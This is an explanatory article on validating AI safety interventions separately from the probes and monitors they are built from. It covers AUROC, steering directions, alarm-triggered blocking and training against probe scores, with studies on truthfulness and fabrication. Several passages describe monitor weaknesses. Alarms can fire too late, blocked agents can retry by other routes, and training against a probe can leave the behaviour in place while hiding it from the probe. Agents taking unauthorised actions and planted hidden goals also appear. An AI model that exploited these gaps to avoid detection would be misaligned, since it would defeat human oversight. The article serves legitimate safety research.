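# Validating a safety intervention separately from the detector it was built from

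## Detectors, interventions and how one is built from the other

In AI safety, a detector is a component that scores or flags an unwanted behaviour of an AI system, such as lying to a user or helping with a cyberattack. An intervention, also called a safety lever, is a mechanism that changes what the system does. Developers often build interventions from detectors they already have. This saves work, because someone has already found the behaviour and shown in a test that the detector picks it out. The intervention still needs a separate test to show whether it works.

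For example, a company might want to release an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email client or a file store. The agent occasionally takes actions nobody authorised. The company's engineers have a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, and it flags these actions with an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Does that result justify using the probe to prevent the actions?

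An AUROC of 0.95 is realistic. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, report 0.94 for a probe that reads an agent's internal state just before the agent issues an unauthorised call. But an AUROC like this measures how well the probe ranks recorded cases in which nobody intervened. It doesn't measure what the agent does after an intervention, so it can't show whether intervening would prevent the call.

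### What detectors read

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A mid-sized model has several thousand per layer. A linear probe, the simplest kind of detector, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For example, with only three activations, (2, 1, −3), and weights of (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−3) = 2. The weights form a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it.

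One simple way to get the weights is to take the difference between two averages. The AI company Anthropic did this in 2024 for its "defection probes", which predict when a model with a deliberately planted hidden goal will act on that goal. The researchers ran texts with known labels through the model, stored the activations at the last token, and subtracted the average for one label from the average for the other. The difference is the direction, and projecting a new text's activations onto it gives that text's score. One of the labelled sets had only two texts, which both asked whether the assistant is a helpful AI, with the answer yes in one and no in the other.

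The alternative is to train the weights to predict the labels with as little error as possible. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this sort, some of them small neural networks. Google runs such probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A prompt has many tokens, so the designer also has to choose how to combine their scores. Averaging them can hide a short harmful passage in a long document, and taking the highest score avoids this.

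A text monitor works from what a system reads and writes, and needs no access to its activations. It is usually a second language model prompted to judge the first. The coding agent Claude Code has one in its auto mode, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it judges the agent's riskier tool calls before they run. The monitor receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that it can't persuade the monitor to approve something. Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

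Running a second language model over everything is expensive, whereas a probe reuses numbers that the model computes anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving at six orders of magnitude, with performance comparable to that of medium-sized language-model monitors. Hence a common arrangement in which the probe looks at every case and only the doubtful ones go on to a text monitor. The pair together is again a detector, with error rates of its own. ("Monitor" on its own, here and below, means any detector that runs during use.)

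### From a score to an alarm

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but it is easier to grasp as a probability. Pick one harmful case and one harmless case at random: the AUROC is the chance that the detector gives the harmful one the higher score, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

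where S⁺ is the score of a random harmful case and S⁻ that of a random harmless one. Suppose four unauthorised runs of an agent score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five harmless runs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 20 pairs. The unauthorised run has the higher score in 18 of them (the harmless run at 0.7 outranks those at 0.6 and 0.4), so the AUROC is 0.90.

This calculation doesn't use a threshold, the score above which the detector fires, but an alarm needs one. At a threshold of 0.75, the detector fires on two of the four unauthorised runs and none of the harmless ones. Its detection rate, the share of harmful cases on which it fires, is 50%, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases on which it fires, is 0%. At a threshold of 0.35, the detection rate rises to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 20%. The AUROC is 0.90 at both thresholds.

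A detector's AUROC does little to determine its performance at any one threshold. Suppose that, of 100 harmless runs, five score above every unauthorised run and 95 score below every one. The AUROC is exactly 0.95. If the deployer can tolerate false alarms on only 4% of harmless runs, the detector catches no unauthorised runs, but at 5% it can catch them all. Real score distributions are rarely this extreme, but the example explains why Gao insists that an operator never deploys an AUROC. The operator deploys a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold.

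Anthropic gives figures for the monitor in one product, Claude Code. Its false-alarm rate was 0.4%, the share of harmless calls it blocked in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Its detection rate was 83%, based on only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

### A running example

This example is invented and uses round numbers. An office agent handles mail, calendars and shared files for a firm. In 10% of test runs it takes an unauthorised action, such as sending a folder to an outside address without asking. Its probe has an AUROC of 0.95, as in the opening question. At the firm's chosen threshold, the probe detects 80% of the runs with an unauthorised action, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. These rates are per run, so a run with three alarms counts once.

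Of 1,000 test runs, 100 contain an unauthorised action. The probe fires on 80 of these and on 45 of the other 900. This means 64% of its 125 alarms are correct, and the probe misses 20 unauthorised actions.

The detection figures do not show that every one of the 80 correct alarms would prevent the action it flags, or that the agent would otherwise behave as it did in the test. Both assumptions are needed to forecast that the probe will reduce unauthorised actions from 10% of runs to 2%. Gao sorts claims about activation monitors into levels according to the evidence behind them, but leaves the benefit of intervening out of those levels and assigns it a separate audit.

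### Three routes from detector to intervention

What exactly the deployer has to assume depends on what the engineers do with the score.

| Route | What the developer does | What this assumes beyond good detection |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Shifts the activations along the probe's direction while the model runs | Moving the model along that direction changes the behaviour |
| Alarm-triggered action | Stops, blocks, resets, rolls back or escalates when the score passes the threshold | The alarm comes in time, and the action leaves things better than carrying on would have |
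| Training against the score | Adjusts the model's weights so that the score falls | A lower score means less of the behaviour |

Steering adds the probe's direction to the activations or subtracts it. An early example, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), used probes to find the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, then shifted those activations toward the true side at every token the model generated. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) writes a probe's reading as w·h, where w is the probe's direction and h is the activations. Steering replaces h with h + a‖h‖w, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and a sets the strength. Reusing the probe's direction is tempting because the same w can be used in both formulas.

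An intervention on the office agent would push its activations away from "unauthorised". Subtracting 1.5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the toy activations above, (2, 1, −3), gives (1.1, −0.2, −3), and the probe's score drops from 2 to 0.5. Because the direction has length 1, this subtraction lowers the score by 1.5 for any activations in any model. The drop at that point is therefore arithmetic, and only the agent's later actions can show whether the push did anything useful. It may not, because a direction can predict a behaviour by picking up something that tends to accompany the behaviour without causing it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, call it a hidden premise that the direction that detects a behaviour also controls it, and good detectors have failed as steering directions.

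Steering also has a drawback that the detection figures don't measure. Unless it is applied selectively, it acts on all 1,000 runs, including the 900 in which the agent was doing nothing wrong. Any change it makes to those 900 runs, such as clumsier writing or needless refusals, is a side effect. Only developers who have a probe and access to the activations can use steering, since a text monitor supplies no direction to add.

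An alarm-triggered action works with any detector and can be mild or drastic. When the Claude Code monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the denial with an instruction to look for a safer way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and turns to a human, or ends the process if no human is there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an entire long session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The choice of action determines how much a false alarm disrupts the work. In Claude Code, a false alarm leads to one retry, but Anthropic says the same 0.4% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false alarm killed the session.

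Timing matters as much. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robots. A monitor can recognise failing runs quite accurately and still raise the alarm too late for recovery, or interrupt a run that would have succeeded. Software agents have the same problem with actions they can't undo. Suppose that 40 of the office probe's 80 correct alarms come after the agent has sent the folder out. Then 60 unauthorised actions go through instead of 20, which is 6% of runs rather than the forecast 2%, and the 45 harmless runs are still interrupted. A blocked agent may also try again a few steps later by some other means, in which case the alarm only delays the action.

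The last route is to use the detector's score in training, which changes the model permanently. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the model writes answers during training and a probe scores the activations behind each token, with scores above 0 meaning "unwanted". The training objective adds a penalty for every token that scores above −1, and a second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to what they were. Other developers subtract the score from the reward in reinforcement learning, or use it to label which of two answers the model should prefer. A text monitor's score can be used in these ways too.

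All of these reward the model for a lower score, which it can achieve either by dropping the behaviour or by keeping it and representing it in a form the probe no longer detects. Suppose the office agent triggers 10 alarms per 1,000 runs after such training, down from 125. The firm cannot tell from the alarms alone which of the two has happened, and it has optimised against the one instrument it was relying on. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) states this warning in its title. Partly for this reason, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares a frozen probe with one refitted to the model's current activations after every update. Refitting is meant to keep the score tied to the behaviour, but checking whether it does also requires measuring the behaviour.

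Real systems combine the routes and so depend on the assumptions of each. Fayyazi and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe fires on 10% of authorised critical actions. The first time it fires in a session, the system discards the agent's proposed step and has the agent write it again under steering. From the second alarm on, an approver must agree before the action runs. This design works only if the steering changes what the agent proposes, the alarm fires before the tool call goes out, and the approver can tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. The AUROC of 0.94 is indirect evidence that the alarm will work as required, but it isn't evidence about the steering or the approver.

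## Why the best direction for detecting is often not the best for steering

The direction that best separates two kinds of activations may not be the one that changes the model's behaviour most when we shift activations along it. We can see why in a model with only two activations.

### A worked example with two activations

A simplified office agent has an internal state of two numbers, x and y. Its engineers want it to ask before acting without permission, so they build a probe that separates situations where it has permission from those where it doesn't. On average, x is 1 higher when permission is missing. Later layers use only x to determine how likely the agent is to ask first. But x also rises in long conversations. The other number, y, tracks only conversation length, and its average is the same with and without permission.

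The difference between the two averages (the mean difference, Δμ) is therefore (1, 0). Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for x and 0.2 for y. Their correlation is 0.9 because conversation length affects both.

A detector that reads only x is mediocre. The gap between the classes and the standard deviation of the noise are both 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 if the noise is Gaussian. Reading only y is no better than chance. Using both works much better, because y indicates how much of x comes from the length of the conversation. Suppose the agent has permission in a long conversation with activations (0.9, 0.2) and lacks it in an ordinary one with (1, 0). The x values are nearly the same, but subtracting 4.5 times y from x gives scores of 0 and 1. Over all cases, the subtraction keeps the gap between the classes at 1 but cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.44,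 which raises the AUROC to 0.95.

There is a formula that finds the right subtraction. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how they vary together. Here its rows are (1, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.04), where 0.18 is 0.9 × 1 × 0.2. If both classes are Gaussian and share the same Σ, no score has a higher AUROC than a projection onto

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

In the example, w is about (5.3, −23.7), or (0.22, −0.98) when scaled to length 1. Most of the weight is on y, which on its own carries no information about permission.

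Now use both directions for steering, with a push of length 1 each time.

| Direction of the push | AUROC as a detector | Change in x, which drives the behaviour | Change in y | Change in the best detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Best detector, (0.22, −0.98) | 0.95 | 0.22 | −0.98 | 1.00 |

The push along the detector moves the behaviour 22% as far as the other push. Most of it goes into y, which shifts by nearly five of its standard deviations. It also raises the detector's score more than four times as much as the other push does, so an engineer who compared the two by that score would choose the less effective one.

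Pushing harder along the detector's direction doesn't solve this. Raising x by 1 takes a push 4.6 units long, which also lowers y by 4.5, more than 22 standard deviations. No real conversation would produce such a value, so there is little reason to expect the rest of the model to work normally on it.

This example depends on the engineers having labelled each run by whether the agent had permission. If they had labelled it by whether the agent asked first, y would have added nothing once x was known, and the best detector would have used only x. Many probes are trained on labelled texts, such as true and false statements, rather than on behaviour, so a developer who reuses one for steering can't assume that it ignores features like y.

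### Filters and activation patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem interpreting classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a filter from an activation pattern. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the recording channels. An activation pattern describes how strongly and with what sign the signal appears in each channel.

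Haufe and colleagues' simplest example has two channels. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best filter is (1, −1), with equally large weights on both channels. The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal appears only in the first channel. In another example, the best filter puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel as on the informative one. They imagine a surgeon who decides where to cut from classifier weights. The surgeon could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue, even though the classifier is accurate.

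A probe is a filter that reads a model's activations, while steering changes them. Haufe and colleagues also show how to compute the pattern from the filter. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data. This product is the covariance between each channel and the filter's output. For the office agent, multiplying (0.22, −0.98) by the covariance matrix gives (0.04, 0), which points along Δμ again. (The within-class matrix and the full one give the same direction here.) The filter and pattern point in the same direction when the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but a language model's activations aren't guaranteed to meet these conditions.

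A probe's weights and a shift in activations are different kinds of object, as a change of units shows. Suppose the engineers record y in smaller units, so that every value of y, and every shift in y, becomes ten times larger. The probe's weight on y must then become ten times smaller to give the same score. Adding the weights to the activations as if they were a shift therefore gives a result that depends on the choice of units. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) argues more generally that a probe belongs to the dual space, the space of functions that turn activations into numbers, and that adding it directly to activations is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean. The paper proposes "dual steering", which adds the probe vector in the dual space and, according to its derivation, disturbs other concepts as little as possible.

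Most practitioners use a simpler remedy and steer along Δμ itself. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also supports this, starting from the question of which single vector shifts each unwanted response to a wanted one. It finds that a classifier's direction may be about right while the resulting vector is much too short, whereas in the geometric argument the direction itself is wrong. Which problem matters in practice has to be tested, and comparing a probe with Δμ at one arbitrary strength isn't enough, because the stronger push may simply disrupt the model more.

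### The Fraunhofer experiment

Sadeghi and Becker, working at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, ran the comparison with disruption held constant. They used three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from different families: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Instead of comparing two directions, they built a continuous family running from detector to mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

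The term λI adds λ to the variance of every activation, which makes the correlations between activations count for less. As λ grows, the direction cancels less noise and approaches that of Δμ. For the office agent, λ = 0 gives the detector (0.22, −0.98), λ = 0.05 gives (0.45, −0.89), and λ = 0.5 gives (0.95, −0.32). With a real model, λ must be above zero anyway, because the model has thousands of activations per token and the researchers had fewer labelled examples than that, so Σ has no inverse. They report λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per activation, so that its values can be compared across models.

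They measured disruption as the change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They calculated this change as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For each model and concept, they limited the strength of every direction so that it caused no more disruption than Δμ does at a strength chosen in advance.

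The main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the probe separated true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe separated positive from negative Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the odds of a positive word after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

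In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was not the best steering direction. Detection peaked near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering peaked much closer to the mean difference (Δμ), at λ between 10τ and 316τ, where detection was worse. In the most extreme case, Gemma's Δμ for truthfulness steers the model despite an AUROC of only 0.60, so selecting steering directions by detection performance would have ruled it out.

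For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had only 21% of the steering effect of Δμ in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. The angle between the two directions explains most of this gap. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect by assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour. That share is the cosine between the direction and Δμ, which is 0.25 to 0.46 at the detector end of the family and 0.22 in the office example. The disruption budget allows a push along these directions to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as one along Δμ, which isn't enough to compensate. The prediction located the steering peak correctly in all six combinations, but it underestimated the effects in Gemma, where a large part of Δμ appears neither to detect nor to steer.

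To check whether the result depended on the choice of layer, the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. Steering peaked closer to Δμ than detection did in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where Δμ didn't steer at all. The separation also appeared when they rotated the activations toward a direction instead of adding the direction to them, in the four combinations where rotation could reach the disruption budget.

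### The exception for sentiment

Sentiment at first looked like a counterexample. The best sentiment probes steered about as well as Δμ, with 99% to 111% of its effect. A direction partway along the family did better than both, beating Δμ by 27% to 56% on held-out reviews. A developer who tested only sentiment might have concluded that probes make good steering directions.

Much of this came from using different texts for the probe and for steering. The sentiment probe used the first 120 words of a review, while steering acted on a prompt made of the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When the probe used the steering prompt instead, its direction steered much less well. A similar control for truthfulness used one template without the instruction that the steering prompt had originally included. The table gives the effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the effect of Δμ, at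 equal disruption.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

With matched texts, the advantage of an intermediate direction for sentiment disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The 130% figure for truthfulness in Gemma is unusual. Removing the instruction cut the effect of Δμ to about a third of its earlier size, so the detector's direction outperformed a much weaker baseline. Steering still peaked closer to Δμ than detection did in all six combinations of model and concept.

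There is solid evidence that the best directions for detection and steering differ for these concepts and models, but not that Δμ is always the best direction for steering. Even for truthfulness, an intermediate direction worked clearly better than Δμ at some other layers. Changing the prompt can also turn a good steering direction into a poor one without much change in the AUROC. For sentiment, the best AUROC fell by only 0.014 to 0.025 with the matched texts.

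Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They tested single directions computed by formula, not trained or nonlinear probes. They measured shifts in likelihoods, which can be too small to change the model's answer. Interventions that disrupt neutral sentences equally may not disrupt the task equally. The truthfulness results come from one dataset, which supplied both the directions and the test questions. A deployer who wants to steer an agent away from unauthorised tool calls therefore can't assume that the 21% or the 64% will apply, and would need to measure the effect in their own setting.

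### Steering toward "I don't know"

In one experiment, Sadeghi and Becker did count changed answers. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, they collected one main answer and five random samples. They then computed a direction separating questions with no correct answer among the six from questions with at least one. Steering along this direction should make a model abstain where it would otherwise be wrong.

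Among wrong answers for which none of the six attempts was correct, the researchers classed an error as uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated it, and as confident if at least four did. Steering along Δμ raised abstention on uncertain errors by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, but on confident errors by only 5, 4 and 2 points. It also turned 7%, 3% and 1% of correct answers into abstentions.

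A random direction at the same disruption raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7, 9 and 1 points, so disruption alone does not explain the effect of Δμ. But the intervention mostly removes errors that were already unstable. Nearly all the confident errors remained, and in many applications these are more dangerous because asking the same question again gives the same wrong answer. Steering also rarely corrected errors. Among wrong answers for which some sample had been right, Δμ corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, about as many as the random direction (6%, 6% and 9%).

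The gap between detecting and steering was smaller for this concept. In Qwen and Gemma, the probe's direction raised abstention on uncertain errors about as much as Δμ did. In LLaMA, it raised abstention by 32 points, compared with 44 for Δμ. This is a second reason not to treat the truthfulness figures as typical of every behaviour.

The researchers also tried using the probe to select questions and Δμ to steer. They required this combination to keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers as unselective steering. Only Qwen met both requirements. In LLaMA, the combination kept 65% of the gain. In Gemma, it kept 95% but saved only one of the five correct answers that unselective steering had lost, so the Gemma result rests on very few questions.

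### Moving a probe or a steering direction to another model

Developers often replace their models and want to reuse their tools. The activations of two models have different dimensions and meanings, so a direction from one can't be used in the other without translation. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between each pair of models on neutral text and used them to transfer both probes and steering directions.

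Probes and steering vectors need different translations between models because a probe is a set of weights applied to activations, while a steering vector is a shift added to them. If a matrix M turns model A's activations into model B's, a shift δ in A becomes Mδ in B. Applying A's probe weights w to model B requires a reverse map N that turns B's activations back into A's, so the new weights are Nᵀw. Probes translated with the steering method performed near chance in every transfer into Gemma.

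With the right translations, probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC. Mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. A firm whose probe still detects well on a new model therefore can't assume that steering transferred equally well.

The contrast is less clear than it looks from the 11 out of 12 result. AUROC can stay close to 1 even when separation drops considerably, and on a scale without that ceiling the probes did better in only 9 of the 12 comparisons. Nine pairs were inconclusive under the categories the researchers had fixed beforehand. The 12 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same three models. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may explain part of the lost steering.

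### Readable information that the model doesn't use

So far the argument has assumed that the model uses the difference between the two classes. In the office example, later layers used x. If they had instead used a copy of the same information somewhere else, both AUROCs would still be 0.76 and 0.95, but a push along Δμ would have no effect on the behaviour. Computing the activation pattern wouldn't reveal this, because it shows where a signal appears, not what depends on it. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) similarly concludes that knowing whether a model predicts brain recordings or makes predictions from them isn't enough to settle causal questions, which also depend on how the experiment was set up.

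Even when a probe reads the property itself rather than something correlated with it, later layers may never use that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this the probe causality problem. The concern goes back to work on smaller language models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that models can encode linguistic properties incidentally, so a probe can find properties that the task doesn't require. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed the information a probe had found to see whether the model's behaviour changed. How well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much the property mattered for the task.

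A detector can find information in a model's activations that doesn't determine the model's output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had to pick one of several competing values and picked the wrong one. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

Intervening can also work where probes perform poorly, which matters to anyone who uses probes to decide where to intervene. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts with ones from another image flipped the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the same parts, but replacing them no longer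 affected the answer. Choosing the layer with the highest probe AUROC would therefore have led to the final layer instead of the middle ones.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a published truth probe to Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, to rank 16,384 features by how strongly the probe's direction aligns with each one and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would give about 0.6. The other 88 features that the probe weights most heavily were not among the 100 to which the answer is most sensitive.

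Removing features that were on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Yet removing the features that only the probe relied on shifted the probe's reading almost five times as much as removing the shared ones. On statements that the researchers had not used to rank the features, the gap in flipped answers narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The result also comes from only one probe in one model.

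In a sample of 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", without improving the model's accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues had found features that influence the answer, but removing them made the model answer "false" more often, whether or not that was correct.

A weak steering result can have two causes that call for different responses. If the probe's direction is tilted toward activations that only cancel noise, the developer can switch to Δμ or something near it, using the labelled data they already have. If the model doesn't use the information at that layer, steering along a better direction there won't help. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a possible case of the second problem in a Gemma model. A probe direction could detect whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, even on prompts unlike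 those used to build it, but steering along it didn't reliably change the model's later choices about risk. A developer can identify a tilted direction from stored activations and their labels, but to find out whether the model uses the information, they have to change the activations and record what the model does.

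## Results when detectors were turned into steering directions

In 2026, several research groups steered language models along directions that detect a behaviour and recorded what the models did. Detection mostly worked much better than steering. But failed steering isn't always evidence against the direction, because sometimes no steering could have produced the result the researchers were looking for.

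### Questions about things that don't exist

Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, about 50 invented entities and 50 real ones. When asked about an invented entity, such as the capital of the nonexistent country Norlandia, the model often makes up an answer. Yet from layer 5 on, a probe on its activations separates the invented entities from the real ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000). A single attention head also separates obscure real entities from well-known ones (0.993), so the activations seem to reflect more than the odd spelling of invented names.

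The researchers first steered along the mean difference between the two sets of activations. If this direction controlled the behaviour, the model should have declined more questions. Instead, it declined fewer questions and made up more answers.

Galeone and colleagues also built a direction from the model's output vocabulary. The last step of a language model has one row of weights for each token, and pushing the activations along a row makes that token more likely. They averaged the rows for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". Steering along this direction cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% on 100 invented entities, and the model still answered all 50 real questions.

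Both directions separate invented from real entities almost perfectly, so a developer couldn't have told from the detection scores which would help and which would harm. The two directions are nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.11).

Two other interventions based on detectors did nothing useful. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature that fires on unknown names, by up to 50 times, left refusals unchanged and reduced the number of correct answers by two. Switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguish the two classes had no effect. The last layers mostly promote a copy of the entity's name, so the model's top prediction after a question about Norlandia is "Nor". Removing the detection component from the activations hardly changes that prediction.

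The researchers then tried to combine detection with control. They built a refusal direction from words such as "No" and "cannot", and rotated the vocabulary-based detector 15° toward it:

d = cos 15° · d_detect + sin 15° · d_⊥,

where d_⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detector. The rotation raises the cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12 to 0.37. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for 30 obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for 30 plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions, a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

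This is a large improvement over no steering, but there is little evidence that the rotation caused it. The test on new questions didn't include the unrotated detector at the same strength. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the unrotated detector produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18. Galeone and colleagues also don't report results for random directions in this experiment, though general disruption is an unlikely explanation because there was only one false refusal.

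### Why the angle doesn't predict success

The same researchers found a behaviour that one direction both detects and controls. When asked for data in the JSON format, Gemma 2-2B always wraps it in code fences, which are lines of backticks. The researchers built the direction by subtracting the output row for the backticks from the row for an opening brace. Projecting activations onto this direction separates fenced from clean output. Adding it to the activations removed the fences on every arithmetic query they used, and the JSON remained valid and the answers correct. The added vector was only 0.6% of the length of the activations. None of 100 random directions of the same size removed the fences, and neither did any of ten directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens.

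Galeone and colleagues tested whether behaviours could be sorted in advance by the angle between the detector and the direction that controls the behaviour, which would be 0° for format and about 83° for invented entities. They rejected the idea for three reasons.

The 0° for format comes from comparing a vector with itself. When they instead built a format detector from activations, as they had for invented entities, it was almost perpendicular to the controlling direction, although format is easy to steer. There is also no single detection direction to measure from. The two perfect detectors of invented entities have cosines of 0.12 and −0.06 with the refusal direction, where chance is about 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions. They did find that the controlling direction for format also detects the behaviour almost perfectly, whereas the refusal direction detects invented entities with an AUROC of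 only about 0.7. A developer can run that check only after finding a controlling direction, which requires an intervention.

Results from other models confirm that the angle is uninformative. Llama-3.2-1B has a cosine of 0.20, close to Gemma's 0.12, yet it refuses every question about an invented entity without any steering. Gemma 2-9B has a cosine of 0.13 and makes up answers like the smaller Gemma model, but the same intervention has much less effect on it. Similar cosines across models are also partly to be expected, because the researchers used the same word lists for every model, and the lists for the detector and the refusal direction overlap in favoring "I" and disfavoring "The".

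### Correcting wrong answers

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to turn false answers into true ones, which, unlike declining to answer, requires knowledge of the subject. They gave 500 trivia questions to each of seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict wrong answers. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. In five of the seven models, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector than the probe.

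The steering intervention added the mean difference in activations between right and wrong answers at one layer, just before the first word of the answer. The correction rate was 0% at all six strengths in every model, a total of 42 combinations.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The smallest model answered only 13% of the questions correctly, and a model that never learned a fact can't produce it, however well the probe detects the error. Roy and colleagues didn't separate these cases from errors in which the model had the answer available. A correction rate of exactly zero is also suspicious, because the seven models gave roughly 2,400 wrong answers in total and almost any disturbance should turn a few of them right by luck. Random directions did so for Sadeghi and Becker on questions where the model had a correct answer available. Roy and colleagues report neither a random-direction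 control nor a positive control (a behaviour their method is known to change). The steering may have been too weak or too brief to affect the answers at all.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, dealt with both problems. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. If at least six of the ten answers were correct, Liu classed the wrong ones as "overthinking", since the model could evidently reach the right answer. A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 72% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.67. That is weak, since always guessing "other" would give 67% accuracy, but another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 82% accuracy.

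Liu then tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 new questions, varying the direction, layers and strength. None reliably raised accuracy. The main version, which chose the direction by type of error, changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Taking the majority vote over ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so there was room for improvement. Steering from "incorrect" toward "correct" in general, along the part that the error directions have in common, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

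Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined in detail, and two of the three did much more harm than good. The same code also changed refusals when Liu used it with a refusal direction. This test provides the positive control that the trivia study lacked. Nine further versions on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed accuracy by less than one point either way.

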